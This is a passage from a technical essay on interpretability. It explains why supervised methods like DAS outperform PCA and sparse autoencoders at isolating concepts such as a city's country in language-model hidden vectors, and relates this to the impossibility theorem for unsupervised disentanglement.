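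It isn't clear why the new methods do better. The non-linear version is much more flexible than the other but performs almost the same on RAVEL, so its extra network doesn't seem to matter much there. The organisers warn that very flexible featurisers can find variables that the model doesn't have, and they call for more controls before anyone treats the higher scores as evidence of better explanations.

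An unsupervised method has since improved on SAEs as well. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model that divides the space of hidden vectors into overlapping regions. Each region has a centre and a few directions along which the vectors in it tend to vary. The featuriser describes a hidden vector h by where it lies and how it differs from the centre:

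$$h \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(h)\,\big(\mu_k + W_k\hat{z}_k\big)$$

Here R_k(h) is the probability that the vector belongs to region k, μ_k is the region's centre, and ẑ_k gives the vector's coordinates along the region's own directions, which are the columns of W_k. PCA and SAEs use the same directions everywhere, whereas an MFA can use different ones for different topics, such as emotions and films.

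Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs on two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million hidden vectors per MFA. The largest MFA had about 32,000 regions with ten directions each, or roughly 350,000 coordinates in total. Like an SAE, an MFA is trained without labels, and the experimenter still has to find out which coordinates belong to a concept.

On MIB's localisation tasks, the MFA reportedly outperformed large SAEs, beat DBM in five out of eight cases, and was often competitive with DAS. If these results hold up, the failure to beat neurons is a weakness of PCA and current SAEs rather than of unsupervised featurisers in general. DAS is still the strongest method in the comparison, which covers only two models at two depths each.

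## Where the gap comes from

DAS differs from the unsupervised methods in at least six ways, and any of them could help explain why it scores higher on RAVEL and MIB:

- The objective: DAS training favours directions that change the model's output as intended, while PCA and SAE training favours directions that describe the hidden vectors well.
- The selection step: researchers have to pick out the components or latents for a concept, and they may miss the best ones.
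- Reconstruction error: an SAE loses part of the hidden vector.
- The grain of the dictionary: a latent may be much narrower than the concept, or may combine it with another concept.
- The number of dimensions swapped: a larger feature usually changes more of everything.
- The training data: DAS trains on the kind of prompts used in the test, while most SAEs train on general text.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but several hold some of them fixed. They suggest that the objective is the main cause of the gap for both PCA and SAEs. Poor selection probably explains much of PCA's result in the original RAVEL, and reconstruction error contributes to some of the lowest SAE scores.

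### Selection

MIB comes closest to isolating the selection step, because Mueller and colleagues selected neurons, principal components and SAE latents with the same kind of counterfactually trained mask. Even with this mask, SAE latents scored 8 to 11 points below DAS on the RAVEL attributes, averaged over layers, so poor selection alone can't explain the gap.

The method of selecting components seems to have mattered more for PCA than for SAEs. When Huang and colleagues selected components with a probe, PCA scored 13 points below masked neurons on unseen entities. MIB used a mask instead, and PCA scored 3 to 6 points below masked neurons on the RAVEL attributes. For SAEs, the deficit was about 4 points with the probe and 1 to 4 points with the mask. These comparisons are rough because the language models and the SAEs also differ between the two benchmarks.

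A trained mask could still miss good latents, especially if training is short. For the colour questions, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask with thousands of gates for only about 40 updates (eight passes over about 300 pairs in batches of 64). On RAVEL, they trained for longer, with roughly 230 updates for Llama 3.1 and 940 for Gemma 2. If short training were hurting the SAE masks, we might expect a smaller gap on Gemma 2, but the gap is nearly the same on both models.

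Another experiment used a selection step that was more generous to SAEs. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the MIB task in which the model has to choose the right name to complete a sentence about two people. They built a supervised dictionary from labels for the two names and their order. They then tested how well they could edit the model's hidden vectors with this dictionary and with several SAEs, for example to change one of the names.

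For each prompt, a greedy algorithm chose which active latents to remove and which to add from a second prompt that differed only in the intended way. It aimed to bring the edited vector as close as possible to the second prompt's vector. An SAE could therefore use different latents for the same concept in different prompts, and nobody had to interpret them. The SAEs still controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. A search based on the model's output instead of distance might have found better edits, but selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference because the algorithm chose latents separately for each prompt.

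### An illustration with two concepts

A small made-up example shows how the objective can cause trouble even if selection is perfect. Suppose a model stores two concepts, A and B, in two neurons. Each concept is always either 1 or −1, and later layers take A from the first neuron and B from the second. The concepts usually agree: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each occur 45% of the time, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each occur 5% of the time. The correlation between A and B is then 0.8, and the covariance matrix is

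$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

PCA returns the two diagonals. The first component, (1, 1)/√2, has a variance of 1.8, and the second, (1, −1)/√2, has a variance of 0.2. Suppose we want to change only A, with (1, 1) as the base and (−1, 1) as the source. Swapping the first component gives (0, 0), which leaves both concepts undecided, and swapping the second gives (0, 2). Swapping both gives the intended (−1, 1), but this copies the whole source vector and works only because the base and source agree on B.

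An SAE with four latents and no offset can represent the data perfectly in at least two ways. It can have one latent for each value of each concept, so that every vector activates two latents with a value of 1 and the L1 penalty is 2. Or it can have one latent for each combination of values, such as "A and B are both 1". Each combination is a vector of length √2, so a single latent with a value of about 1.41 can reconstruct it, and the L1 penalty is about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours latents that merge the two concepts.

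No other code that rebuilds the vector exactly with zero offset can have a smaller sum of latent values. The dictionary's columns have length one, so the values must add up to at least the vector's length.

If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (−1, −1), we need (−1, 1) to change A and keep B. The table lists every vector that a swap can produce in each space.

| Feature space | Possible results |
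|---|---|
| Principal components | (1, 1), (−1, −1) |
| SAE with one latent per combination | (1, 1), (0, 0), (−1, −1) |
| A's and B's own axes | (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) |

The SAE has a latent for (−1, 1), but it is inactive on both inputs, so swapping it does nothing. Training the mask better would not help, because a mask can only select features that are available in the space. Swapping the first axis gives the right answer.

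The example is unusual because both concepts are always present. Most concepts are absent from most text, so two unrelated ones rarely occur together and an SAE gains less from merging them. But RAVEL's attributes are more like A and B, since every city has a country, a continent and a language.

The correlation also doesn't change which option the SAE's penalty favours, since the penalties are 1.41 and 2 for all four vectors. The size of the dictionary matters more. Ten such concepts need 20 latents if each value has its own, but 1,024 if each combination does. A dictionary with a few hundred latents can't have one for every combination. Merging would presumably reduce the penalty most for combinations that occur often, and correlated concepts produce such combinations.

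### What the multi-task loss adds

We can use the same pair to see what DAS learns. Let DAS swap a single direction at an angle θ to A's axis. With base (1, 1) and source (−1, −1), the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}}=\big(-\cos 2\theta-\sin 2\theta,\ \cos 2\theta-\sin 2\theta\big)$$

The first coordinate should be negative, because A should change. The Cause margin is how far it falls below zero, cos 2θ + sin 2θ. The second coordinate should stay positive, so the Iso margin is its value, cos 2θ − sin 2θ.

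At θ = 0 both margins are 1. The Cause margin is largest at 22.5 degrees, where it is 1.41, but the Iso margin there is 0, which leaves B undecided. A method that trains only on prompts about A can therefore lower its loss by tilting the direction towards B. The sum of the two margins is 2 cos 2θ, which is largest at θ = 0. For this pair, the combined cross-entropy loss is also lowest at θ = 0, so adding the Iso loss brings the direction back to A's axis.

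The tilt comes from the correlation between the concepts. If we draw bases and sources at random from the data, the average Cause margin is largest where tan 2θ = 0.8, at about 19 degrees. If the concepts were uncorrelated, the Cause margin alone would be largest at θ = 0. In either case, the sum of the average Cause and Iso margins is 1 + cos 2θ, which is largest at θ = 0.

RAVEL shows a similar trade for unseen cities, where adding the Iso loss raised the average Iso score and lowered the average Cause score.

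The example also shows that the choice of directions matters separately from the choice of loss. Multi-task masking and MDAS use the same two kinds of training example, but multi-task masking can select only neurons, while MDAS can select any direction. In Huang and colleagues' results, MDAS scored 6 points higher on unseen entities and 12 points higher on unseen prompts.

### The number of dimensions swapped

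A method could also score badly because it swaps too much or too little. Huang and colleagues varied the size of each method's feature from about 1% to about 50% of the available coordinates. Larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores. If size were the only difference between the methods, they would all offer the same trade-off between the two scores. But MDAS had fairly high Cause and Iso scores with a feature that took up only about 4% of the dimensions.

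The GPT-2 small experiment shows that a large feature can still be selective. Chaudhary and Geiger found that DAS swapped 76% of its rotated coordinates to change a city's country at layer 1, while the mask swapped 89% of neurons. Despite this small difference in size, DAS preserved the continent far more often. It had evidently put most of the information about the continent into the quarter of the space that it didn't swap, whereas there was no similar group of neurons for the mask to leave out.

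Most of an SAE's latents are inactive on any one input, so its numbers have to be read differently. In the OpenAI SAE at the same layer, about 98% of the latents were inactive, and the mask for changing the country swapped about 70% of the active ones. Like the neurons, these latents didn't separate the two attributes cleanly.

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions for DAS in advance, but let each mask select any number of coordinates without a penalty. DAS used only 16 dimensions for the position of the right answer in the multiple-choice tasks, yet it beat masked neurons by 11 to 14 points on colour questions with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This makes it unlikely that DAS wins there by swapping more of the vector.

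The results for the answer's letter are less informative because DAS swapped half of the residual stream, compared with an eighth for the RAVEL attributes.

### Reconstruction error

The harm from reconstruction error depends on the intervention. If the model receives only the reconstructed vector, it may lose unrelated facts. Adding the error back can leave part of the tested concept in the error term, where swapping features can't change it.

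Chaudhary and Geiger used each SAE to rebuild the vectors at layer 5 of GPT-2 small without swapping anything. The OpenAI SAE preserved 88% of the model's correct answers on prompts from the country test and 90% on prompts from the continent test. The Bloom SAE preserved 77% and 86%, and the two end-to-end SAEs preserved between 61% and 84%. Even with the best SAE, reconstruction alone lost about a tenth of the model's correct answers.

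An SAE's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many facts the model loses. On the country-test prompts, the end-to-end SAEs had about two and a half times the Bloom SAE's error but preserved more of the facts. Chaudhary and Geiger take this as weak evidence that end-to-end training helps preserve what the model can do. The evidence is weak partly because the Bloom SAE preserved more of the facts on the continent-test prompts.

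Facts lost in reconstruction can't account for the whole gap. The OpenAI SAE preserved nearly all of the facts at layer 1 but still did no better than neurons. MIB avoided all of this loss by adding the SAE's reconstruction error back, and SAE latents still didn't beat neurons.

It is harder to say how much information about the tested concepts stays in the error. Makelov and colleagues propose a test that replaces the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden vector with the average reconstruction and keeps the error. If the model still does the task well, the error must contain information that the model can use. MIB doesn't report this test for its SAEs, so information left in the error could explain some of the remaining gap there.

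### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting and absorption both change how broad a concept each SAE latent covers. As a dictionary grows, a latent for mathematics might split into separate latents for geometry and topology. With absorption, a general latent remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. A latent for words that start with S might not activate on "short", because the latent for that word also encodes its first letter.

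The sparsity penalty encourages both. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "labrador" along two perpendicular directions and adds both for a labrador, each with a strength of 1. An SAE with separate latents for the two concepts has an L1 penalty of 2 on every labrador. If the labrador latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector by itself with an activation of 1.41. The dog latent then activates only on other dogs. The penalty falls by the same amount as in the example with A and B, without any extra latents.

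Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that this result is hard to avoid. He studies the best dictionaries for the L1 objective, ignoring the limits of any particular encoder. If one latent in such a dictionary is active only when another is, the two must have the same direction.

The proof relates the angle θ₁₂ between the directions of latents 1 and 2 to the values the latents take. If latent 2 is shifted to have an average of zero and scaled so that its lowest value is −1, then −cos θ₁₂ must lie within the range that latent 2 covers while latent 1 is off. If latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador", latent 2 is always at its lowest value when latent 1 is off. The range then contains only −1, so cos θ₁₂ must be 1 and the two directions must be identical.

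Dorrell checked this condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents, using the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. The SAE's training objective would remove nested latents anyway, so their absence is poor evidence that the language model has no nested concepts.

Nested concepts are common in RAVEL, where a city's country determines its continent. If a latent for "India" has absorbed the Indian cities from a latent for "Asia", we can change Mumbai's continent only by swapping the India latent, which also changes its country. No set of latents would then change every Asian city's continent without also changing some city's country.

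A smaller dictionary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dorrell shows that if an optimal dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", part of the labrador direction has to go into the dog latent rather than the error. Similarly, a latent for "Asia" might point partly towards India, so switching it on would also push the country towards India.

Making the dictionary larger doesn't eventually give the right concepts either. If a vector activates two latents and there is room for another, a single latent in the vector's direction can reconstruct it with a lower loss. With enough latents, the best dictionary can have one for every training vector, or one for every group of vectors in the same direction from the offset. Dorrell illustrates the second case by training a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross. Only four latents became active, one for each arm.

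If an SAE had an unlimited number of latents, each one would stand for an entire hidden vector. Swapping the latents of two inputs would then either copy the whole source vector or produce a vector that represents neither input, so the SAE would do no better than the baseline that swaps the entire vector.

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the sentences about two people and found that even a binary concept often split into many more than two latents. Many of these latents had no clear interpretation. The same over-splitting appeared in simple toy models, which suggests that it isn't specific to GPT-2 small.

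Still, the result for the C²R penalty in the previous section suggests that absorption isn't the main reason for low RAVEL scores.

### Occlusion and the sparsity setting

Makelov and colleagues describe another failure, which they call feature occlusion. When two concepts mattered for the task, their SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the other was only slightly smaller. They reproduced this in toy models. Occlusion is a serious problem for interventions because a concept can have a small effect on the length of the hidden vector but a large effect on the model's answer. DAS avoids this problem because its loss depends on the answer.

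The sparsity setting can also remove weak concepts. Suppose one concept adds a vector of length a to the hidden vector, and a latent with value z points in exactly the right direction. In Dorrell's version of the loss, the latent contributes

$$(a-z)^2+2\lambda z$$

which is lowest at z = a − λ, or at zero if a is smaller than λ. With λ at 0.3, a concept of strength 1 gets a value of 0.7, and a concept of strength 0.2 gets no latent at all. Adding more latents doesn't help. Dorrell shows that once no vector's error is longer than λ, an extra latent can't lower the loss. This threshold can't fully explain occlusion, however, since occlusion also affects concepts that are nearly as strong as their neighbours.

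A weaker penalty reduces this loss but doesn't guarantee that the latents match the model's concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs without an L1 penalty. It assumes that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by adding their directions together, and that the SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. It shows that, for certain arrangements of the concepts, the model's own directions are an optimal dictionary. Even with this dictionary, the latents can have the wrong values.

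One of their examples has three concepts in two neurons, at 120 degrees to each other, like the example in the section on SAEs. If the concepts have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder computes 0.3 for the first and 0 for the others:

$$0.7-\tfrac12(0.5+0.3)=0.3,\qquad 0.5-\tfrac12(0.7+0.3)=0$$

The third value is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. The two weaker concepts are lost, even though the dictionary contains their directions. In another example, the latents are also in the wrong order, so the strongest concept no longer appears strongest.

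Cui and colleagues prove that these problems disappear as the concepts become extremely sparse, because then almost every vector contains at most one concept. This condition is hard to meet because a hidden vector for a city has to support answers about at least six attributes and may also carry information about the rest of the sentence.

In a top-k SAE, the number of active latents k plays the role of the penalty. The example with A and B shows how it can be set wrongly. If k is 1, the SAE has to merge the concepts, because it can't rebuild the vector from one latent for A alone. If k is 2, separate latents for A and B work perfectly, but so does the merged code. The objective no longer favours either, so setting k correctly makes separation possible without making it likely. (The next section discusses when unlabelled data can settle such a choice.)

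### The training data

DAS trains on the same kind of prompts that the benchmarks use for testing. A general SAE's latents have to cover everything from recipes to computer code, so we might expect it to do worse on questions about cities.

There is some evidence that mismatched training data contributes to the gap. Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on the task's sentences about two people and others on general web text. The SAEs trained on the task sentences could edit a concept by changing fewer latents, but they still fell short of the supervised dictionary.

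Results on RAVEL and MIB suggest that training data doesn't explain the gap. RAVEL's SAEs were trained on sentences about the right type of entity, and MIB's on far more text without that focus, but neither did better than neurons. The data can't explain PCA's failure on RAVEL either, because Huang and colleagues computed its components from vectors for RAVEL's own prompts.

A mismatch between training and test data can also change what a latent represents. When Dorrell applied the GPT-2 SAE to English Wikipedia, he again found no pairs that violated his condition, but he found some with French and German Wikipedia and with code. One latent that seemed to represent French loan words in English text was active across much of the French text. Another, which represented islands and beaches on web text, activated inside nested indentations in code. A label based on one kind of text may therefore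 be wrong for another, which matters if researchers choose latents by their descriptions.

### What newer designs fix

Top-k, gated and JumpReLU SAEs avoid much of the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, but they don't remove the incentive to merge concepts. In the two-concept example, a penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU SAEs, would be higher for the separate code, which uses two latents, than for the merged code, which uses one.

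Allowing latents to be negative solves a narrower problem. Ordinary SAEs often use two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent a concept present in many texts, and Dorrell cites evidence that these pairs disappear when latents can have either sign. But in the two-concept example, a signed SAE could reconstruct every vector with the lowest possible loss using just two latents along the diagonals. These latents are the principal components, which don't separate A from B.

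Matryoshka SAEs are the most promising of the common designs for reducing splitting and absorption. Their smallest group of latents must reconstruct the vector on its own, so if that group includes "dog" but not "labrador", the dog latent has to activate on labradors too. This may help explain their better scores on SAEBench's version of RAVEL, though we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reducing absorption.

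End-to-end training may preserve more of the model's knowledge, but it didn't help to separate attributes in Chaudhary and Geiger's tests.

Cui and colleagues' proposal addresses vanishing concepts most directly. It weights each neuron in the reconstruction error, with smaller weights for neurons that mix more concepts. They report that this made the latents easier to interpret, but interpretability is a different test from changing one concept while preserving the others.

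MIB's SAEs predate the wide use of Matryoshka training, so the newer SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 might do better than MIB's results suggest. But they still learn mainly by reconstructing hidden vectors, so it would be surprising if they matched DAS on attributes as closely linked as country and continent.

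## Why unlabelled data alone cannot single out the right features

PCA and SAEs scored lowest of the trained methods on RAVEL. Huang and colleagues write that this fits the earlier finding that "disentangled representations are difficult to learn without supervision". That finding comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), who proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions. They also trained more than 12,000 image models to test existing methods in practice.

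If the theorem explained the low scores, no new SAE design could close the gap. Otherwise, the gap may come from fixable faults in particular methods.

### The theorem

Locatello and colleagues assume that data arise in two steps. First, a random process draws factors z₁, …, z_d independently of each other. For an image, these might be an object's shape, its position and the lighting. The factors then determine the observed data x, possibly with some noise. A representation of x is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one part of the representation. The learner can be given any number of examples of x, but never the factors.

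The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a joint density, which is then the product of the separate densities:

$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(z_i)$$

For any such distribution, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that turn the factors into a new set of factors f(z) with

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\ \text{ for all } i,j, \qquad P\big(f(z)\le u\big)=P(z\le u)\ \text{ for all } u$$

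The condition on the left holds for almost every u and means that each new factor depends on all of the old ones, so the two sets are completely entangled. The condition on the right means that the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent of each other.

For any process that generates images from z, we can define another that draws the new factors first, converts them back to z, and then generates the image as before. Both processes produce the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set of factors is entangled with respect to the other, and a learner can't identify the true set from images alone.

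Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, add that even infinite data would not help. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of this kind of problem. A computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. With more tosses we can estimate the ratio as precisely as we like, but we can never learn whether μ and σ are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20.

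### A rotated Gaussian

The easiest case to picture has two independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2}{2}\right)$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many samples is a round cloud. If we rotate the cloud by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are

$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

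Rotation preserves the distance from the origin, so the density stays the same, and the new coordinates are also independent standard normals. But each new coordinate mixes the original factors. If we raise z₁ by 1 and leave z₂ alone, the first new coordinate rises by 0.71 and the second falls by 0.71.

Any rotation, not just one of 45 degrees, leaves a standard Gaussian vector's distribution unchanged, in any number of dimensions (*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, 2026). Statisticians have long known this problem in factor analysis as the indeterminacy of factor rotation.

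In the toy network from the first section, PCA can't find the rotated axes if all four combinations of inputs are equally common. But the four hidden vectors are the corners of a tilted square, so a method that used more than the variance could measure the tilt. No method could do this with a Gaussian cloud, because it has no corners.

### The proof for other distributions

If the factors aren't Gaussian, a rotation can leave a trace. Factors spread evenly over a square, for example, would be spread over a diamond after a rotation by 45 degrees. Locatello and colleagues get around this by converting the factors to Gaussian ones, mixing them, and converting them back:

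1. Replace each factor with its percentile, a number between 0 and 1. The percentiles are spread evenly, whatever distribution the factor had.
2. Replace each percentile with the value that has this percentile in a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard normals.
3. Multiply them by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. The result is again a set of independent standard normals.
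4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each factor has its original distribution again.

With g for the first step and h for the second, the whole function is

$$f(z)=g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(z)))\big)$$

Every step except the third treats each factor separately, so only A mixes them. Since none of A's entries is zero, every new factor depends on every old one. One suitable choice of A is the reflection I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector. Nearly every choice of v gives a different f, so there are infinitely many such functions.

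Suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and A is the 45-degree rotation. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. The point (0.84, 0.5), which differs only in the first factor, becomes (1, 0) on the normal scale, (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.24) when converted back to the 0-to-1 scale. Changing one old factor has changed both new ones, but the new factors are still spread evenly over the square. However, f is now a curved map instead of a simple rotation.

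### The older result on independent components

Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent signals from mixtures of them, had run into this problem two decades earlier. If the mixing is linear and the signals aren't Gaussian, ICA can recover them up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that this is no longer true if the mixing can be any function, because there are then always infinitely many solutions that differ in more than order and scale. The usual reference is their 1999 journal paper, which Locatello and colleagues cite as a similar result.

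Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the core of the argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Suppose we measure people's height and weight, which are correlated, and want to describe each person with two independent numbers. We can keep the height and replace the weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the weight. We could instead have kept the weight and replaced the height, or started from a combination of the two, such as weight divided by height squared. Each choice gives a pair of independent components that describes the data perfectly, so we cannot use independence to choose among the pairs.

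An appendix to *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) explains how Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended this to any number of variables. They add the variables one at a time, making each independent of those before it, until the data fill a cube evenly. Any reshuffling of the cube that keeps it evenly filled gives another solution.

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 2019 theorem by Locatello and colleagues as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. Locatello and colleagues themselves suggest that the impossibility is perhaps unsurprising, and say that their main novelty is an explicit recipe for factors that are completely entangled with the original ones. For judging SAEs, their experiments are arguably more useful than the theorem.

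### The experiments on images

Locatello and colleagues tested variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress each image into a short code, here ten numbers, and learn to rebuild the image from it. The loss also pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that using a Gaussian brings back the original rotation problem.

The six methods in the study encourage the ten numbers to be independent in different ways. β-VAE gives more weight to the push towards a Gaussian, while AnnealedVAE gradually lets the code carry more information. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the numbers. The two versions of DIP-VAE penalise covariance between them.

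The seven datasets contain pictures of simple shapes, cars and other objects, and the researchers know the true factors behind each picture. Three are variants of the same set of shapes, with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream*. Six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets made 12,600 combinations. Locatello and colleagues scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, including the D in DCI.

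No method was consistently the best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a lucky run with a bad penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether the lucky runs could be picked out without labels, but found no consistent relationship between the disentanglement scores and label-free quantities such as reconstruction error and training loss. They also tried using labels to choose the method and penalty strength on one dataset, then applying those settings to another. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well as a model picked at random. The 2020 figures come from a longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello,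 Bauer and colleagues, 2020).

| Where the chosen settings had to work | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same measure | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same dataset, random measure | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Random dataset, same measure | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Random dataset, random measure | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%, so the settings hardly transferred. Even on the same dataset, they didn't help tell good seeds from bad ones. The longer study covered more than 14,000 models and added photographs of a robotic arm, but the shares stayed at 37% and 59%.

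The methods achieved what their penalties were designed to do, but optimising this stand-in for disentanglement didn't reliably produce disentanglement. A VAE's encoder gives a range of possible codes for each image, and codes sampled from this range became less correlated as the penalty increased. However, researchers normally use the middle of the range as the representation, and for most methods this became *more* correlated.

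Some of the variation may come from the measures themselves. The longer study shows two models that look about equally disentangled to the eye. They score 0.66 and 0.33 on one measure but 0.77 and 0.94 on DCI, which reverses their order.

The large effect of the seed is what we would expect from the theorem. If many different codes achieve nearly the same loss, the random starting point decides which one the network learns. The effect doesn't prove this explanation, because training can also end in different places for other reasons. The study also used only one network architecture and six penalty strengths per method, so some methods might do better with other settings. Locatello (2021) later reported in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset were enough to train and identify disentangled models.

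### Factors behind the data and concepts in a network

Huang and colleagues claim only that their result fits this earlier work, and they are right. But the theorem is about a different problem, so we can't use it to explain RAVEL's scores without several further steps.

The theorem is about the factors that generate the data, whereas RAVEL is about the concepts a trained network uses, and the network provides evidence about those concepts. Suppose a hidden vector consists of the two Gaussian factors above, and the later layers compute the answer to one question from z₁ and the answer to another from z₂. The original and rotated coordinates describe the hidden vectors equally well, but in an interchange intervention, swapping z₁ changes only one answer, while swapping the first rotated coordinate can change both. An experimenter can detect this difference by comparing the model's outputs,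 without human labels.

The learner in the theorem doesn't have this option, and neither do PCA and ordinary SAEs, because their objectives ignore the later layers. Training on unlabelled data doesn't require ignoring those layers. End-to-end SAEs use them, though only to preserve the output of unedited vectors.

RAVEL's attributes also don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem requires independent factors and a city's country determines its continent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors. Darmois's construction suggests a way to get such a result by converting the dependent factors to independent ones, mixing those, and converting them back.

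The density requirement is harder to get around, because it means that the factors vary continuously, whereas a continent is one of six values. Suppose two independent yes-or-no factors are "yes" 30% and 10% of the time. Their four combinations have probabilities of 3%, 7%, 27% and 63%. These are all different, so we can't exchange any two combinations without changing the distribution, and the theorem's conclusion fails. If both factors are "yes" half of the time, every combination has a probability of 25% and the ambiguity returns. Whether discrete concepts escape the problem therefore depends on their frequencies and on whether they are independent.

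Finally, the theorem covers arbitrary generative processes, including ones that no network would contain. Hidden vectors come from one particular trained model, whose later layers process them with matrix multiplications and fairly simple non-linear functions. If the model stores concepts as directions, many of the curved maps in the proof are ruled out, leaving mostly linear mixtures. Linear mixtures are a serious problem only if the data are close to Gaussian. Hidden vectors aren't exactly Gaussian. The Qwen Team, for example, had to remove a few extremely long ones before training their SAEs. But a sum of many independent contributions tends to look more Gaussian than its parts, and a hidden vector may well be such a sum, so the useful departures from a Gaussian could be quite small in most directions.

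### Ties and wrong preferences

The theorem concerns codes that fit the data equally well. PCA and SAEs don't always treat such codes as equal, because each method has assumptions that favour some codes over others. PCA favours perpendicular directions of high variance, and an SAE favours codes with few active latents or small values. Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement may be possible if a method's assumptions suit the data. A low score on RAVEL could therefore mean that the method's assumptions were wrong, rather than that disentanglement is impossible.

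In the previous section's example with concepts A and B, the L1 penalty clearly favoured the code that merged them, so the theorem isn't needed to explain this failure. The codes tied only in a top-k SAE with two active latents.

Unlabelled data can't settle that tie without another assumption, and the obvious one, that the features are independent, makes things worse. It rules out the pair A and B, because their correlation is 0.8. But it allows A to be paired with *whether A and B agree*, because they agree 90% of the time whatever the value of A. If we start from A = B = 1 and change A to −1 while keeping the agreement fixed, B also becomes −1, so changing one feature changes both concepts. B and the agreement are independent too, so independence doesn't determine which of the two pairs to use.

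Similarly, a code for cities might have one coordinate for the country and another for whether the city's language is the usual one in that country. This describes the world's cities efficiently, but changing the country coordinate from France to Japan would also change the language.

There is weak evidence that wrong preferences are a bigger problem for SAEs than ties. If ties were the main problem, we would expect scores to vary widely between random seeds, as they did for VAEs. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, however, scores on SAEBench's version of RAVEL barely varied between seeds. But this result comes from one configuration, and SAEs with different latents can still get similar scores.

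### Why the theorem gives no ranking

Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that no unsupervised method is guaranteed to find the right features. Because this applies equally to all of them, the theorem doesn't imply that an SAE should beat PCA, as it did on RAVEL, or that an unsupervised MFA should beat large SAEs, as Shafran and colleagues report for MIB. It also doesn't imply that a supervised method will succeed.

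RLAP learns its subspace from attribute labels, but it scored little better than the SAE. If the SAE scored low mainly because it lacked labels, RLAP should have done much better. DAS, which learns from the effects of swaps, clearly improved on both. The kind of supervision seems to be what matters, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between kinds.

PCA and the SAE also had some supervision on RAVEL, because a probe trained on attribute labels selected their coordinates. The theorem still applies to them, and labels used only to select among fixed coordinates may not be enough to isolate a factor. In the rotated Gaussian, for example, each coordinate contains equal amounts of both factors, so no choice of coordinates isolates either one, even if the selector knows the labels perfectly.

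### What the hidden vectors leave open

A narrower version of Huang and colleagues' inference holds despite these objections. Several codes can describe the same hidden vectors equally well, and we can't tell from the vectors alone which code matches the concepts people care about.

Suppose a model stores a city's position as a point on a flat map. We could describe the point by how far north and how far east it lies, or by how far north-east and how far north-west. Both pairs of axes reconstruct the hidden vectors perfectly. If cities were spread evenly in all directions, no statistic of the vectors would favour either pair. People who want to change a city's latitude need the north–south axis, but their reason for wanting it lies in human conventions about maps. (Llama 2 7B may not be so tidy, since even MDAS couldn't fully separate latitude from longitude.)

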